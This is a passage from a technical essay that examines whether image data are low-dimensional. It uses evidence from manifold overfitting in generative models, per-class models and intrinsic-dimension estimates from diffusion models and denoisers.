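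The success of these systems is good evidence that photographs are compressible, which is the weakest of the five claims people make when they call images low-dimensional. But the length of Stable Diffusion's code depends only on the image's resolution. The model encodes a 1,024 × 1,024 photograph as 65,536 numbers and a 512 × 512 photograph of the same scene as 16,384, whether the scene is a crowded street or the cup on its table, a scene that can vary in only five ways.

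## What the failures of generative models imply about the shape of image data

Designers choose the length of a generative model's code but not how the model fails, so its failures can be evidence about the shape of image data. If images lie on a low-dimensional surface, or on several separate ones, certain models should fail in predictable ways and certain repairs should help. Researchers have found such failures on image data, and some of the repairs work well. However, most of these results can also be explained without low dimension.

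### Fitting a density to data with no thickness

Many generative models learn by maximum likelihood, which means that training adjusts a probability density over pixel space to make the average log density of the training images as high as possible. Suppose the data are points in the plane that all lie on the horizontal axis, with a Gaussian spread of variance 1 along it. The model is a Gaussian with variance s² along the axis and v across it. Its average log-likelihood is

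$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi s^2)-\frac{1}{2s^2}-\tfrac12\log(2\pi v).$$

All the points lie on the axis, so the last term grows without limit as v shrinks, whatever the value of s. A model with s = 3, which is three times too wide, scores 0.65 nats lower than the correct one, but reducing its v by a factor of 3.7 makes up the difference.

In this example, training could still correct s because s and v are separate settings. In a deep network, the same weights affect both, and the density of images can become thin in thousands of directions. As with the VAE loss discussed earlier, a tiny gain in fit can then outweigh a mistake in the distribution.

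Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*, named this failure manifold overfitting. The model finds the surface but gets the distribution along it wrong. They proved that maximum likelihood allows this for any sufficiently flexible density over the whole of pixel space. Take any smooth distribution on the manifold, right or wrong, and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. As σ shrinks, the noisy distribution approaches the chosen one, while its density on the manifold grows like

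$$\sigma^{-(D-d)}.$$

The likelihood of the real images therefore goes to infinity even if the chosen distribution is wrong. The theorem also applies to VAEs with few latent coordinates, because their pixel noise model gives every possible image some density.

Unlike ordinary overfitting, manifold overfitting does not produce a low likelihood on new images, because those images also lie on the manifold. It can persist even with unlimited data.

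The theorem shows that a high likelihood doesn't guarantee the right distribution. It doesn't show that training will produce a wrong one, but this happened in two small experiments by Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues. They trained a VAE on data that equalled 1 with probability 0.7 and −1 otherwise, and only 53% of the VAE's samples were positive. They also trained an energy-based model, a network that outputs an unnormalised log density, on points around a circle. The model learned the circle but put the highest density at the top, although most of the data were on the right.

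### Compressing first as a repair

If a mismatch in dimension causes the failure, removing the mismatch should help. The two-step remedy is to train an autoencoder, freeze it, and then fit a density to its codes. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that if d numbers are enough to reconstruct every image exactly, the codes of a smooth distribution on the manifold have an ordinary density in d dimensions. Maximum likelihood can then learn that density, and decoding its samples gives the right distribution of images.

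Dai and Wipf's second VAE was an earlier version of this remedy. It learns from noisy codes, which fill the latent space even when κ is larger than d because the unused coordinates contain noise instead of a constant.

The table gives FID scores (lower is better). The flow is a normalising flow, a reversible network that turns Gaussian noise into samples. Scores are comparable only within each paper, because the two papers used different networks.

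| Paper and model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Wipf: VAE | 54.5 | 60.0 | – | 76.7 | 60.5 |
| Dai and Wipf: VAE, then second VAE | 12.6 | 29.3 | – | 72.9 | 44.4 |
| Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues: VAE | 197.4 | 188.9 | 311.5 | 270.3 | – |
| Same, larger VAE | 184.0 | 179.1 | 300.1 | 257.8 | – |
| Same, larger VAE, noise added to images | 185.9 | 183.4 | 302.2 | 257.8 | – |
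| Same, VAE and flow trained together | 163.2 | 158.5 | 252.6 | 261.8 | – |
| Same, VAE, then flow | 70.3 | 73.0 | 52.9 | 175.1 | – |

Extra capacity doesn't explain the improvement, since the larger VAEs gained little. The most informative comparison is between the last two rows, which use the same networks. Training the VAE and the flow together gave an FID of 163.2 on MNIST, while training them one after the other gave 70.3. This fits the theory, because joint training can use the flow's weights to make the density thinner instead of correcting the distribution. Dai and Wipf also found that training their two stages together was no better than using the first stage alone.

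Models that don't learn by maximum likelihood, such as GANs, should benefit less from a second step, and Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues found that the ones they tested did benefit less.

Their results for autoregressive models, which generate an image one value at a time, are less clear. On MNIST, a one-step model trained with added noise had a better FID (34.7) than the two-step version (72.0). Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues call such scores unreliable, because the two-step images looked better to them in all 44 cases. They may be right, but then FID is also weaker evidence where it favours the two-step models.

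A VAE generates images from standard Gaussian codes, so its samples get worse whenever the codes of real images follow a different distribution. A second step can help with this mismatch whatever its cause. Dai and Wipf also tested a VAE with a fixed decoder variance γ, which keeps the likelihood from growing without limit. It scored 52.0 on MNIST, only slightly better than the 54.5 it scored with a learned γ, although blurring may account for part of that score.

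Data that fill the whole space could produce the same failure if they varied very little in most directions, because a small improvement in γ would again outweigh a mistake in the distribution of the codes. The repair's success is therefore evidence that images lie close to a lower-dimensional surface, but not that they lie exactly on one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the noise experiment, in which the data had full dimension but the VAEs did no better.

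The repair doesn't show what that lower dimension is. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues used codes of 20 numbers without tuning that length, and Dai and Wipf used 64. Both choices remove nearly all of a mismatch of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so both could work whether the true dimension was 10 or 60. Stable Diffusion also works with far longer codes.

### Score matching and the pixel grid

A related problem affects networks that learn the score, the gradient of the log density. One way to train a score network s on clean images is to minimise the average of

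$$\operatorname{tr}\nabla s(x)+\tfrac12\|s(x)\|^2,$$

where the trace adds up how quickly each component of s changes along its own axis. In the example with points on a line, a Gaussian with variance v across the line has the score −y/v in that direction, where y is the distance from the line. This contributes −1/v + y²/(2v²) to the average. Every data point has y = 0, so the contribution falls without limit as v shrinks. If we add noise of variance t to the points, y² averages t, and the contribution has a minimum at v = t.

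Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, observed something similar on CIFAR-10. Their score network's loss fell at first and then fluctuated irregularly, but it converged when they added Gaussian noise of variance 0.0001 to pixel values between 0 and 1. They attributed the fluctuations to the images lying on a low-dimensional manifold.

Rounding pixel values could have the same effect, because the possible stored images form a finite set with no volume, and a density can rise without limit on such a set. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove in their 2024 survey that this instability is unavoidable for any full-dimensional density that approaches a distribution on a set of zero volume, whether or not the set is a manifold. The theorem therefore covers television static saved with 8 bits per value.

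The noise that Song and Ermon added has a standard deviation of 2.6 grey levels, which is enough to blur a grid with a spacing of one level and would also thicken a thin surface. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, estimate that rounding limits the resolution of images at a noise variance of about 0.00001, a tenth of what Song and Ermon added. The experiment therefore can't show whether the loss fluctuated because pixel values are rounded or because images lie on a thin surface. Repeating it with 8-bit static would help, because if the loss also fluctuated on static, rounding alone would be enough to cause the effect.

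Rounding is a less plausible explanation for the VAE results. A VAE with 20 latent coordinates reconstructs photographs with errors of many grey levels, so rounding to whole levels should hardly affect it. MNIST has another trivial source of instability, because some pixels near the edge are black in every training image. A density can rise without limit in those directions, whatever shape the digits form. But SVHN's photographs of house numbers have no such border, and they showed the largest improvement.

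Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also report that the best VAEs for images treat each pixel value as one of a set of categories. The probability of a category can't exceed one, so the likelihood can't grow without limit. This cap removes the instability whether a manifold or rounding caused it, so the success of these VAEs isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

### Why a continuous generator cannot make separate islands

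Even without these instabilities, a pushforward model has trouble with data that lie on several disconnected surfaces. Codes drawn from a standard Gaussian can fall anywhere in the latent space, and a continuous decoder turns any path through that space into a continuous series of images. Some codes on a path between a teapot's code and a giraffe's must therefore produce images that are neither, and the model has a positive probability of sampling codes near them.

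*Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, by Brown, Caterini and colleagues, proves this in general. The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that contains all of its probability. For a pushforward model, the support consists of the decoder's possible outputs plus the boundary points of that set. The outputs form a connected set, and adding boundary points can't disconnect it. Drawing the codes from a mixture of Gaussians doesn't help, because the Gaussians overlap and their combined support is still connected.

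The proposition rules out a perfect fit, but the fit can still be very close because the share of generated images that fall into the gap can be very small. Suppose half of the images lie on each side of a gap of width m, and the decoder moves the image by at most L for each unit of code. The codes that the decoder maps into the gap then form a strip at least m/L wide, which has a probability of at least about 0.4m/L. If L is ten times m, at least 4% of the generated images fall into the gap. If L is a thousand times m, the minimum is 0.04%, and the flaw might never be noticed.

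### One model per class

Brown and colleagues based a test on this limitation. They reasoned that classes such as 2s and 8s roughly match the separate pieces of the data, so a separate model for each class should do better than a single model trained on all the images. They used Wasserstein autoencoders (WAEs), whose training pushes the overall distribution of codes toward a Gaussian. Each class model trained on the images in its class for the same number of passes as the single model, so the total computation was the same. As a control, they assigned the images to the separate models at random. They also trained a single conditional WAE that received the class label as an extra input.

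| FID | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One WAE | 19.1 | 51.2 | 89.8 | 146.7 | 145.0 |
| Separate WAEs, random groups | 23.7 | 61.1 | 77.6 | 154.7 | 146.5 |
| Separate WAEs, one per class | 13.5 | 36.8 | 83.7 | 133.3 | 209.9 |
| One WAE, given the label | 9.9 | 36.7 | 172.9 | 142.9 | 206.0 |
| Separate WAEs, one per cluster | 11.4 | 35.3 | 97.6 | 139.2 | 134.3 |

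On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, splitting the data by class helped and splitting it at random hurt, as predicted. On SVHN, the random split did best, and the difference between one WAE and one per class was smaller than the variation between runs. With VAEs instead of WAEs, the SVHN results matched the prediction, with an FID of 86.4 for separate class models, 93.2 for one model and 115.6 for random groups.

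On CIFAR-100, splitting by class made the generated images much worse. Brown and colleagues suspect that the classes contain too few images. But splitting the images at random worked about as well as using a single model. If there were also 100 random groups, they were as small as the classes, so a shortage of images alone would not explain the failure. Brown and colleagues also state that the conditional WAE did better than the plain one on CIFAR-100, which would support their view, but in their table it did worse.

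### From a better FID to a disconnected support

Brown and colleagues argue that disconnected data are the simplest explanation for the improvement. Extra parameters probably don't explain the results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The separate models have more parameters in total, but so do the models trained on random groups, which usually did worse than a single model. The conditional WAE also did well on both datasets with a single network.

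The random groups don't control for the difficulty of the task. Each group is as varied as the whole dataset, while a class contains only similar images, which are easier to learn even if the classes are connected. A single model also has to learn the proportions of the classes, which separate models get right automatically.

The last row of the table suggests that similarity within a group may be enough. Brown and colleagues ignored the labels and used a clustering algorithm to divide each dataset into ten groups of similar images. The clusters worked about as well as classes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and they also beat the single model on CIFAR-100, where classes had failed. The clusters may match separate pieces of the data, as Brown and colleagues hope, but the algorithm would divide even a connected dataset into ten groups. A better control would use data known to be connected, such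 as rendered faces divided into ten ranges of head angle. If separate models also improved the FID there, an improved FID couldn't count as evidence of a disconnected support.

FID scores also cannot distinguish an empty gap from a nearly empty one. If one handwritten digit in a billion fell between a 4 and a 9, the support could be connected, but a decoder that put 4% of its images in the gap would do just as badly as if the gap were empty. Brown and colleagues accept that some classes may overlap, such as 1s and 7s. The experiments therefore support the claim that images form clusters with few images between them, which is weaker than the claim that the clusters are disconnected.

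### Whether the pieces differ in dimension

The union of manifolds hypothesis also allows the pieces to have different dimensions. Brown and colleagues estimated the dimension of each class separately with the MLE, the nearest-neighbour estimator that Pope and colleagues used. The estimates varied widely between the classes of every dataset except SVHN, and the pattern was similar for different numbers of neighbours. They repeated the estimates on random subsets to check that the variation was not due to chance. But differences in noise, texture or the evenness of sampling could also produce different estimates, so the evidence for different dimensions is weaker than its consistency suggests.

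A test with BigGAN shows how a single estimate can hide differences in dimension between sets of images. Brown and colleagues generated golden retrievers from codes of 120 numbers, and the MLE gave 22 dimensions. When they let only one of those numbers vary, it gave 3, although the true dimension is at most one. For the two sets together it gave 5, close to 5.3, the harmonic mean of 22 and 3.

If classes differ in intrinsic dimension, matching each class model's latent dimension to that of its class should improve the images it generates. The improvement was clear for the dataset of generated dog images, but not for the real datasets. Brown and colleagues explain that a few dimensions more or less make little difference once compression has removed hundreds or thousands. This explanation is reasonable, but it leaves the nearest-neighbour estimates as their only evidence that real classes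 differ in dimension.

### A path through grey

Guth and colleagues found evidence that the support of the image distribution is not split into separate pieces. They trained a network to estimate the log probability density of 64 × 64 ImageNet photographs, then changed the brightness and contrast of individual images. Changing the brightness made little difference to the density, while lowering the contrast raised it. Any photograph can therefore fade to a uniform grey, and another can emerge from that grey, without passing through a region of low density. They describe the support as star-shaped, meaning that a straight line within it joins every image to one central point. They also conclude that it is not convex, so the direct line between two photographs may leave it.

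This path from a teapot to a giraffe could consist of real photographs. A photographer could photograph the teapot as thickening fog hides it, then the giraffe as the fog clears. MNIST has no such path, because its digits are all bright strokes on black. Brown and colleagues didn't test whether ImageNet is disconnected, so the two findings may differ partly because the datasets do.

"Support" is also a loose term here, because the network gives every possible image some density. A high-density region can contain almost no probability if its volume is tiny. For a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, the density at the centre is about 10^889 times that at a typical sample, yet nearly all samples lie about 64 units away. Nearly uniform grey images could likewise have a high density but almost never appear in a dataset. A generator would then have the same difficulty as it has with data in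 separate pieces, so the star shape is compatible with the improvements that Brown and colleagues found.

If the support is star-shaped, it can't be a single smooth manifold of low dimension d. The straight line from grey to each photograph would have to lie in the manifold's tangent space at grey, so all photographs would lie in one flat d-dimensional subspace. Even the pictures of a sliding cup don't fit in a flat space with so few dimensions. The images could still have a low dimension everywhere except at grey, like the surface of a cone, which is two-dimensional but has no tangent plane at its tip.

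## Estimates from denoisers and diffusion models

Adding noise to an image shifts it in every direction of pixel space. If the image lies on a low-dimensional surface, most of the shift is off the surface, and a good denoiser can remove that part. It cannot remove the part along the surface, because that shift produces another plausible image. The amount of noise left after denoising therefore indicates how many dimensions the surface has at that image. Since 2022, researchers have built several estimators on this idea. They give roughly ten times as many dimensions as nearest-neighbour methods for handwritten digits, and thousands of dimensions for small photographs of dense texture.

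### How a denoiser learns the score

A denoising autoencoder receives an image with added noise and learns to return the clean original. It doesn't need a short code, because simply copying the input would leave all the noise in place. Suppose y is an image x plus Gaussian noise of variance t in each value. The output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced y, weighted by their probability. The Miyasawa-Tweedie identity links this average to the score s(y, t), the gradient of the log density of the noisy images:

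$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] = y + t\,s(y,t).$$

The denoiser's correction, divided by t, is therefore the score. Pascal Vincent showed in 2011 that training a network to remove noise is equivalent to training it to match the score. A diffusion model is a denoising autoencoder trained to do this for many values of t.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, worked out the density of noisy data near a smooth, closed manifold of dimension d. Let π(x) be the point on the manifold nearest to x. When t is small,

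$$\log p_t(x) \approx -\frac{\|x-\pi(x)\|^2}{2t} - \frac{D-d}{2}\log(2\pi t) + c(x),$$

where c(x) depends on the manifold's curvature and on how the data are spread along it, but not on t.

The gradient of the distance term is (π(x) − x)/t, which points at the nearest point of the manifold and grows as t shrinks, while the gradient of c(x) doesn't grow. At t = 0.0001, noise typically moves an image by 0.01 in each normal direction (a direction perpendicular to the manifold), and the score in that direction is about 100. Along the manifold, the score might be around 1. So with little noise, the score points almost exactly along the normal directions.

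The score therefore contains much stronger information about the surface than about the distribution along it. Li and colleagues conclude that a diffusion model has to learn the surface first, and that a model with an imprecise score can still generate images on the surface, but in the wrong proportions. This resembles the manifold overfitting described in the previous section. However, the expansion assumes that the manifold exists, so, like the theorem about a VAE's active dimensions, it provides a way to measure d if the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold.

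### Three estimators

Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, used the direction of the score. Their rank method makes K slightly noisy copies of an image, computes the score at each copy, and puts the results side by side as the columns of a matrix. Because the columns are almost perpendicular to the manifold, together they span its D − d normal directions. The matrix's singular values $a_1 \ge a_2 \ge \dots \ge a_D$ measure how far the columns extend in each direction. They should be large for the normal directions and close to zero for the d directions along the manifold, so the estimate places the boundary at the largest drop:

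$$\hat d = D - \arg\max_i\,(a_i - a_{i+1}).$$

The number of noisy copies, K, has to be at least the number of normal directions. Stanczuk and colleagues use K = 4D, where D is the number of pixel values in the image, so a 224 × 224 colour photograph would need about 600,000 noisy copies.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, used the density instead. For an image on the manifold, the distance term is zero, and the log density falls by D − d whenever the logarithm of the noise's standard deviation rises by one. Noise thins the data out in the normal directions but changes little along the manifold. Piotr Tempczyk and colleagues had measured this slope in 2022 by training a separate model for each of several noise levels. The new estimator, FLIPD, needs only one diffusion model, because the equation for how noise spreads a density gives the slope directly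 from the score:

$$\mathrm{FLIPD}(x,t) = D + \frac{\partial \log p_t(x)}{\partial \log\sqrt t} = D + t\left(\operatorname{tr}\nabla s(x,t) + \|s(x,t)\|^2\right).$$

For data spread evenly along a straight line in the plane, the score at distance y from the line is −y/t. On the line, the score is zero and the trace is −1/t, so FLIPD gives 2 − 1 = 1.

Kamkari and colleagues proved FLIPD correct only for flat surfaces. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025) addressed this gap in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*. The guarantee applies in the limit as the noise goes to zero. *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* (2026) points out that FLIPD has a scale-dependent error at any fixed noise level.

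The simplest of the three estimators is the denoiser's own training loss. Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025), in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension*, divide the squared error of the denoiser's output x̂ by the noise variance:

$$\frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat x(y)\|^2.$$

On a flat d-dimensional surface, the best denoiser removes the noise in every normal direction and leaves a variance of t in each of the d tangent directions. Its squared error is therefore td, and dividing by t gives d. This method needs only a few noisy copies because it adds up errors instead of counting directions.

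Yeats and colleagues also worked out what happens if the data have some thickness, with a variance of τ in each normal direction. The average loss is then at least

$$d + (D-d)\,\frac{\tau}{t+\tau}.$$

In a large photograph, the second term can be much larger than the first. Suppose the camera adds noise of one grey level to the five-dimensional cup photographs, and the estimator adds noise of 10 grey levels. The fraction is then 1/101, and the estimate is about 1,495 dimensions. Reducing the excess to five dimensions would require estimator noise of about 173 grey levels, which would also hide many small but real variations.

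### Tests with known dimensions

Stanczuk and colleagues generated pictures of squares and of blurred blobs with 10, 20 or 100 free parameters. The rank method estimated dimensions of 11, 22 and 100 for the squares and 12, 21 and 98 for the blobs. For the 100-dimensional pictures, the MLE, the standard nearest-neighbour estimator, gave only 34 to 40. For a curve that winds through all 100 dimensions of its space, the rank method correctly gave 1, while local PCA gave 32.

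It did much worse in Kamkari and colleagues' tests on mixtures of surfaces. This table gives the average error in the estimated dimension of each point.

| Data | Ambient dimension | FLIPD | Rank, largest drop | Rank, other cutoff | MLE | Local PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pieces with 10, 30 and 90 dimensions | 100 | 1.3 | 61.6 | 1.5 | 41.1 | 20.1 |
| Curved pieces with 10, 25 and 50 | 100 | 3.9 | 74.2 | 6.2 | 16.8 | 6.8 |
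| Flat pieces with 10, 80 and 200 | 800 | 14.3 | 715.3 | 18.8 | 72.3 | 0.0 |
| One flat piece with 900 | 1,000 | 3.9 | 100.0 | 24.4 | 819.2 | 219.8 |

The rank method often returned nearly the full ambient dimension. Kamkari and colleagues noticed that the top few singular values were sometimes far larger than the rest, which put the largest drop near the start of the list. Changing the cutoff rule removed most of the error. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) likewise reports that cutting at the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values works better than cutting at the largest difference. FLIPD ranked points perfectly by dimension in all eleven mixtures tested, though it was not always the most accurate estimator.

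Yeats and colleagues tested five surfaces with 16 to 128 dimensions, using only 2,000 points from each. With a transformer as the denoiser and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average error was 3.2 for the denoising loss and 4.3 for FLIPD, compared with at least 20 for the MLE and TwoNN. On one 32-dimensional torus, however, the denoising loss and FLIPD were both off by 29 or more when the denoiser was a fully connected network, while the MLE was off by about 3. Even a theoretically correct method can give a useless estimate if the network has not learned the score well.

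### Digits with 66 to 152 dimensions

On MNIST, the rank method's highest estimate for each digit ranged from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9. The MLE gave between 13 and 14 for the whole dataset. FLIPD, with a fully connected network, averaged about 130 on MNIST and about 170 on Fashion-MNIST.

Stanczuk and colleagues checked their estimate against autoencoders with codes of different lengths. The reconstruction error was still falling steeply at the lengths estimated by the MLE and local PCA, and the gains became small near 152. This suggests that 13 numbers don't capture everything in a digit. But a curve that flattens is weak evidence of a definite dimension, as the Gaussian data in the sections on VAEs showed.

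Diffusion-based methods do less well on a better test, the GAN digits of Lu and colleagues. These digits have at most 16 dimensions, but two of the methods gave estimates above 100. If the estimators make the same mistake on real digits, 152 is far too high. The nearest-neighbour estimate is known to be too low when the true dimension is high, so the two kinds of estimate probably err in opposite directions. Scale may also explain part of the difference. A stroke has dozens of grey pixels along its edge, and when very little noise is added, small independent variations in those pixels would each count as a dimension.

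Estimates for radio images of galaxies show a similar gap. Font-Quer Roset, Mohan and Scaife (2025), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models*, found that the rank method gave far higher values than the MLE, which gave 8 to 40. They think this may be because the MLE and other classical methods underestimate high dimensions. The estimates were also much higher than published ones for natural images. They suggest that noise in the radio images may be why, although they found no strong relationship between an image's estimate and its signal-to-noise ratio. Each estimate rests on only 328 noisy copies of an image with 5,184 pixels, so the size of the estimates deserves little weight.

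### The effect of the network, and what FLIPD tracks

FLIPD requires a choice of noise level. Kamkari and colleagues computed it at 50 levels and looked for a knee, a point where the curve of estimates bends and levels off. On artificial data, the estimate at the knee was usually equal or close to the true dimension. On images of digits and clothing, fully connected networks also produced clear knees.

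The standard network for diffusion models on images is the U-Net, a convolutional network that processes the image at several resolutions. With U-Nets, the curves had either no knee or a knee at a negative dimension, even though the U-Nets generated much better images. Kamkari and colleagues suspect that U-Nets remove fine-grained noise very well but coarse noise less well, though they did not test this. Whatever the cause, the absolute estimates for photographs depend heavily on the architecture.

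The ranking of images is more stable. With U-Nets at a fixed noise level, FLIPD gave low values to plain images and high values to detailed ones. Its rank correlation with the size of the image as a losslessly compressed PNG file was between 0.82 and 0.88 on four datasets. The correlation was between 0.48 and 0.89 for the rank method and never above 0.45 for the two nearest-neighbour methods tested. These results show that FLIPD measures visual complexity, but they are weaker evidence that it measures dimension, because file size does not determine dimension.

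With more noise, the correlation with file size fell, but the estimates still ordered the images from simple to complex. Kamkari and colleagues also ranked 1,600 pictures by applying FLIPD to the pictures' Stable Diffusion encodings. At a moderate noise level, the ranking seemed to reflect what a picture contained more than details such as its colouring. They assumed, but did not test, that encoding a picture preserves its dimension.

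Yeats and colleagues estimated the dimension of generated cat pictures from their codes in Stable Diffusion 3.5. At low noise, both the denoising loss and FLIPD suggested that the pictures occupy most of the code's 16,384 dimensions. At high noise, the estimates fell to zero. The researchers note that 16,384 is less than 8.4% of the number of pixel values, but that upper limit is set by the length of the code.

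### A dimension for data without a surface

A denoiser can give a low estimate of dimension even when the data do not lie on a lower-dimensional surface. One example is the Gaussian data from the sections on VAEs, which have variance λᵢ = 1/i² along the i-th of 150,528 principal directions.

In a direction with variance λ, the best denoiser multiplies the noisy value by λ/(λ + t). If λ is much larger than t, it leaves the value almost unchanged and so keeps the noise. If λ is much smaller, it sets the value close to zero, which removes both the noise and the little variation there was. The average squared error is tλ/(λ + t). Dividing by t and adding up the directions gives

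$$\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+t} = \sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{1}{1+t\,i^2} \approx \frac{\pi}{2\sqrt t}-\frac12,$$

where the approximation holds as long as t is not so small that the sum runs out of directions. The result is about 15 at t = 0.01, 157 at t = 0.0001 and 1,560 at t = 0.000001. At t = 0.000000001 it is about 43,000. Each hundredfold reduction in the noise variance multiplies the estimate by about ten, and no value of t is special. These figures are about π/2 times the 10, 100 and 1,000 directions that an optimal linear VAE keeps when its decoder variance γ has the same values as t.

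FLIPD gives a higher average dimension estimate than the denoising loss on the same data, about 23 versus 15 at t = 0.01, because FLIPD evaluates the score at clean images. Yeats and colleagues found a difference in the same direction on the cat pictures.

A Gaussian can also appear to lie near a lower-dimensional surface. Kamkari and colleagues computed FLIPD for a ten-dimensional Gaussian with a variance of 0.0001 in three dimensions, 1 in another three and 1,000 in the remaining four. The curve had knees at 7 and 4, although the data fill all ten dimensions. A knee therefore marks a gap between large and small variations, which data near a manifold have, unlike the 1/i² data. To support a claim of low dimension, an estimate should stay roughly constant over a wide range of noise levels.

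### Photographs with every dimension from 0 to 4,096

The strongest evidence against a simple low-dimensional picture comes from the network that Guth and colleagues trained on ImageNet photographs. For this analysis they used greyscale versions of 64 × 64 pixels, which have 4,096 values between 0 and 1. They define the effective dimensionality of an image x at noise variance t as the denoising error of the best possible denoiser:

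$$d_{\mathrm{eff}}(x,t)=\frac1t\,\mathbb{E}_y\left[\|x-\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]\|^2 \,\middle|\, x\right].$$

They prove that the same number can be obtained from the rate at which the average log density of noisy copies of x changes with the noise. The definition therefore connects the denoising-loss approach to FLIPD. It doesn't assume that a manifold exists, and it lets the dimension depend on both the image and the scale. As the scale grows, the dimension can fall, but it can also rise, as with a tightly wound spiral that looks like a filled disc from far away.

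With enough noise, every photograph has an effective dimensionality near zero, because the whole collection looks like a single point. As the noise decreases towards zero, the effective dimensionality of every photograph approaches 4,096. At intermediate noise variances, from one billionth to one hundredth, Guth and colleagues found values across nearly this whole range at the same noise level, with some photographs having low-dimensional neighbourhoods and others nearly full-dimensional ones.

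Local dimension varies with the content of the photograph. Images of a small object on a blank background have low-dimensional neighbourhoods even at quite small scales, while images full of dense texture have nearly full-dimensional ones even at quite large scales. The plain images also have far higher probability densities, and densities across the test set differ by a factor of up to about 10^14,000. Textured photographs still appear in datasets because their high-dimensional neighbourhoods give them an enormously larger volume, which offsets their low density.

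Guth and colleagues also report denoising errors for colour versions of the photographs, which have 12,288 values. Dividing these errors by the noise variance gives rough averages over all images. The table uses the better of their two networks at each noise level.

| Noise variance t | Noise in grey levels | Share of the noise left | Average effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000000001 | 0.008 | 96% | 11,700 |
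| 0.00000003 | 0.05 | 90% | 11,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.26 | 90% | 11,100 |
| 0.00003 | 1.4 | 60% | 7,300 |
| 0.001 | 8 | 27% | 3,300 |
| 0.03 | 45 | 8% | 970 |
| 1 | 255 | 1.3% | 160 |

As noise increases from 1 to 45 grey levels, the average dimension estimate falls steadily without levelling off. Even at 45 grey levels, it is more than twenty times the highest nearest-neighbour estimate for ImageNet.

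Guth and colleagues say that their results challenge simple interpretations of the manifold hypothesis. They also find the dimensions too high to explain how learning avoids the curse of dimensionality, and suggest that the density of natural images has another regularity that nobody has yet described.

### How much of this could be the network's error

Guth and colleagues name several limitations of these estimates. Rounding errors, which matter at noise variances of about 0.00001 and below, may explain why the effective dimensionality dips briefly as the noise decreases. Training included no noise variances below one billionth, so the network's behaviour in that range reflects only its built-in biases. Because the network assigns some density to every possible image, its effective dimensionality must eventually reach 4,096 as the noise decreases, whatever the photographs are like.

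Rounding matters even more than this suggests. With noise of 0.05 grey levels, rounding each value to the nearest whole level would restore a stored colour image perfectly. The effective dimensionality of the stored files is therefore practically zero at that scale, yet the networks leave 90% of the noise in place. They treat the images as continuous, which may well describe the original light better, but it means that results for noise below about one grey level reveal little about photographs.

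The network may also be biased at larger scales. Two networks trained on separate halves of the data assigned nearly the same densities once each had 100,000 images, so the results do not depend on which photographs were used for training. Both networks could still share the same bias, and nobody knows the true density to compare them with. Since no denoiser has a lower average error than the best possible one, the measured average errors can only be too high. The measured error for a single image could also be too low, because a network may have lower error than the best possible denoiser on some images and higher error on others.

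Camera noise is unlikely to explain the high averages. By the thickness formula, independent noise in each value would have to be about 5 grey levels to produce the 27% in the table. That is a lot for photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, since shrinking averages many original pixels into one. A much better denoiser could lower the averages, but its error would have to be about 77 times smaller to bring the average at 8 grey levels of noise down to 43 dimensions.

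### Which versions of the hypothesis survive

If these estimates are roughly right, natural photographs do not lie near a single manifold with one fixed, low dimension. Images of a blank wall and a gravel path differ too much in dimension at the same scale. The union of manifolds hypothesis allows for different dimensions, but the union would have to include pieces of almost every dimension, some nearly as high as the number of pixels, and the dimension of the pieces would have to change with the scale.

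Closeness to a low-dimensional surface survives if we accept a large enough distance. Suppose photographs have a mean squared distance of ε from a d-dimensional surface that is nearly flat at the scale of the noise. A denoiser could then simply move each noisy image to the nearest point on the surface, with an average squared error of about td + ε. The best denoiser does at least as well, so the average effective dimensionality is at most

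$$d+\frac{\varepsilon}{t}.$$

If the network is close to the best denoiser, the average of 970 at a noise variance of 0.03 implies that the typical distance from any such surface with 43 dimensions is at least about 12 grey levels per value. Such a surface could still capture a scene's layout and main objects while missing the texture.

Claims about dimensionality fit these results best when they state a scale, because effective dimensionality is defined at a scale. But a low value at a coarse scale is weak evidence that images lie on a low-dimensional surface, since the Gaussian data have an effective dimensionality of only 15 at t = 0.01. The results also don't imply that images are incompressible. By the network's estimate, a greyscale photograph needs about 4.2 bits per pixel instead of 8.

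These methods cannot test whether images lie exactly on a manifold. That question concerns the limit as noise goes to zero, where rounding and the network's inductive biases determine the estimate. The light reaching the camera may still lie exactly on a manifold, but for textured scenes that manifold would need either thousands of dimensions or folds too fine for the denoiser to resolve.

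## Whether learning behaves as if images were low-dimensional

Estimates from denoisers put the intrinsic dimension of highly textured photographs in the thousands, yet networks learn to classify and generate photographs from about a million examples. The usual explanation is that images have low intrinsic dimension. If so, learning should get harder as that dimension rises, and the number of pixels should hardly matter. Researchers have tested both predictions with classifiers. They have also looked for signs of low dimension in how fast networks improve as they get larger, how few measurements are needed to reconstruct an image, and which quantities a network can predict.

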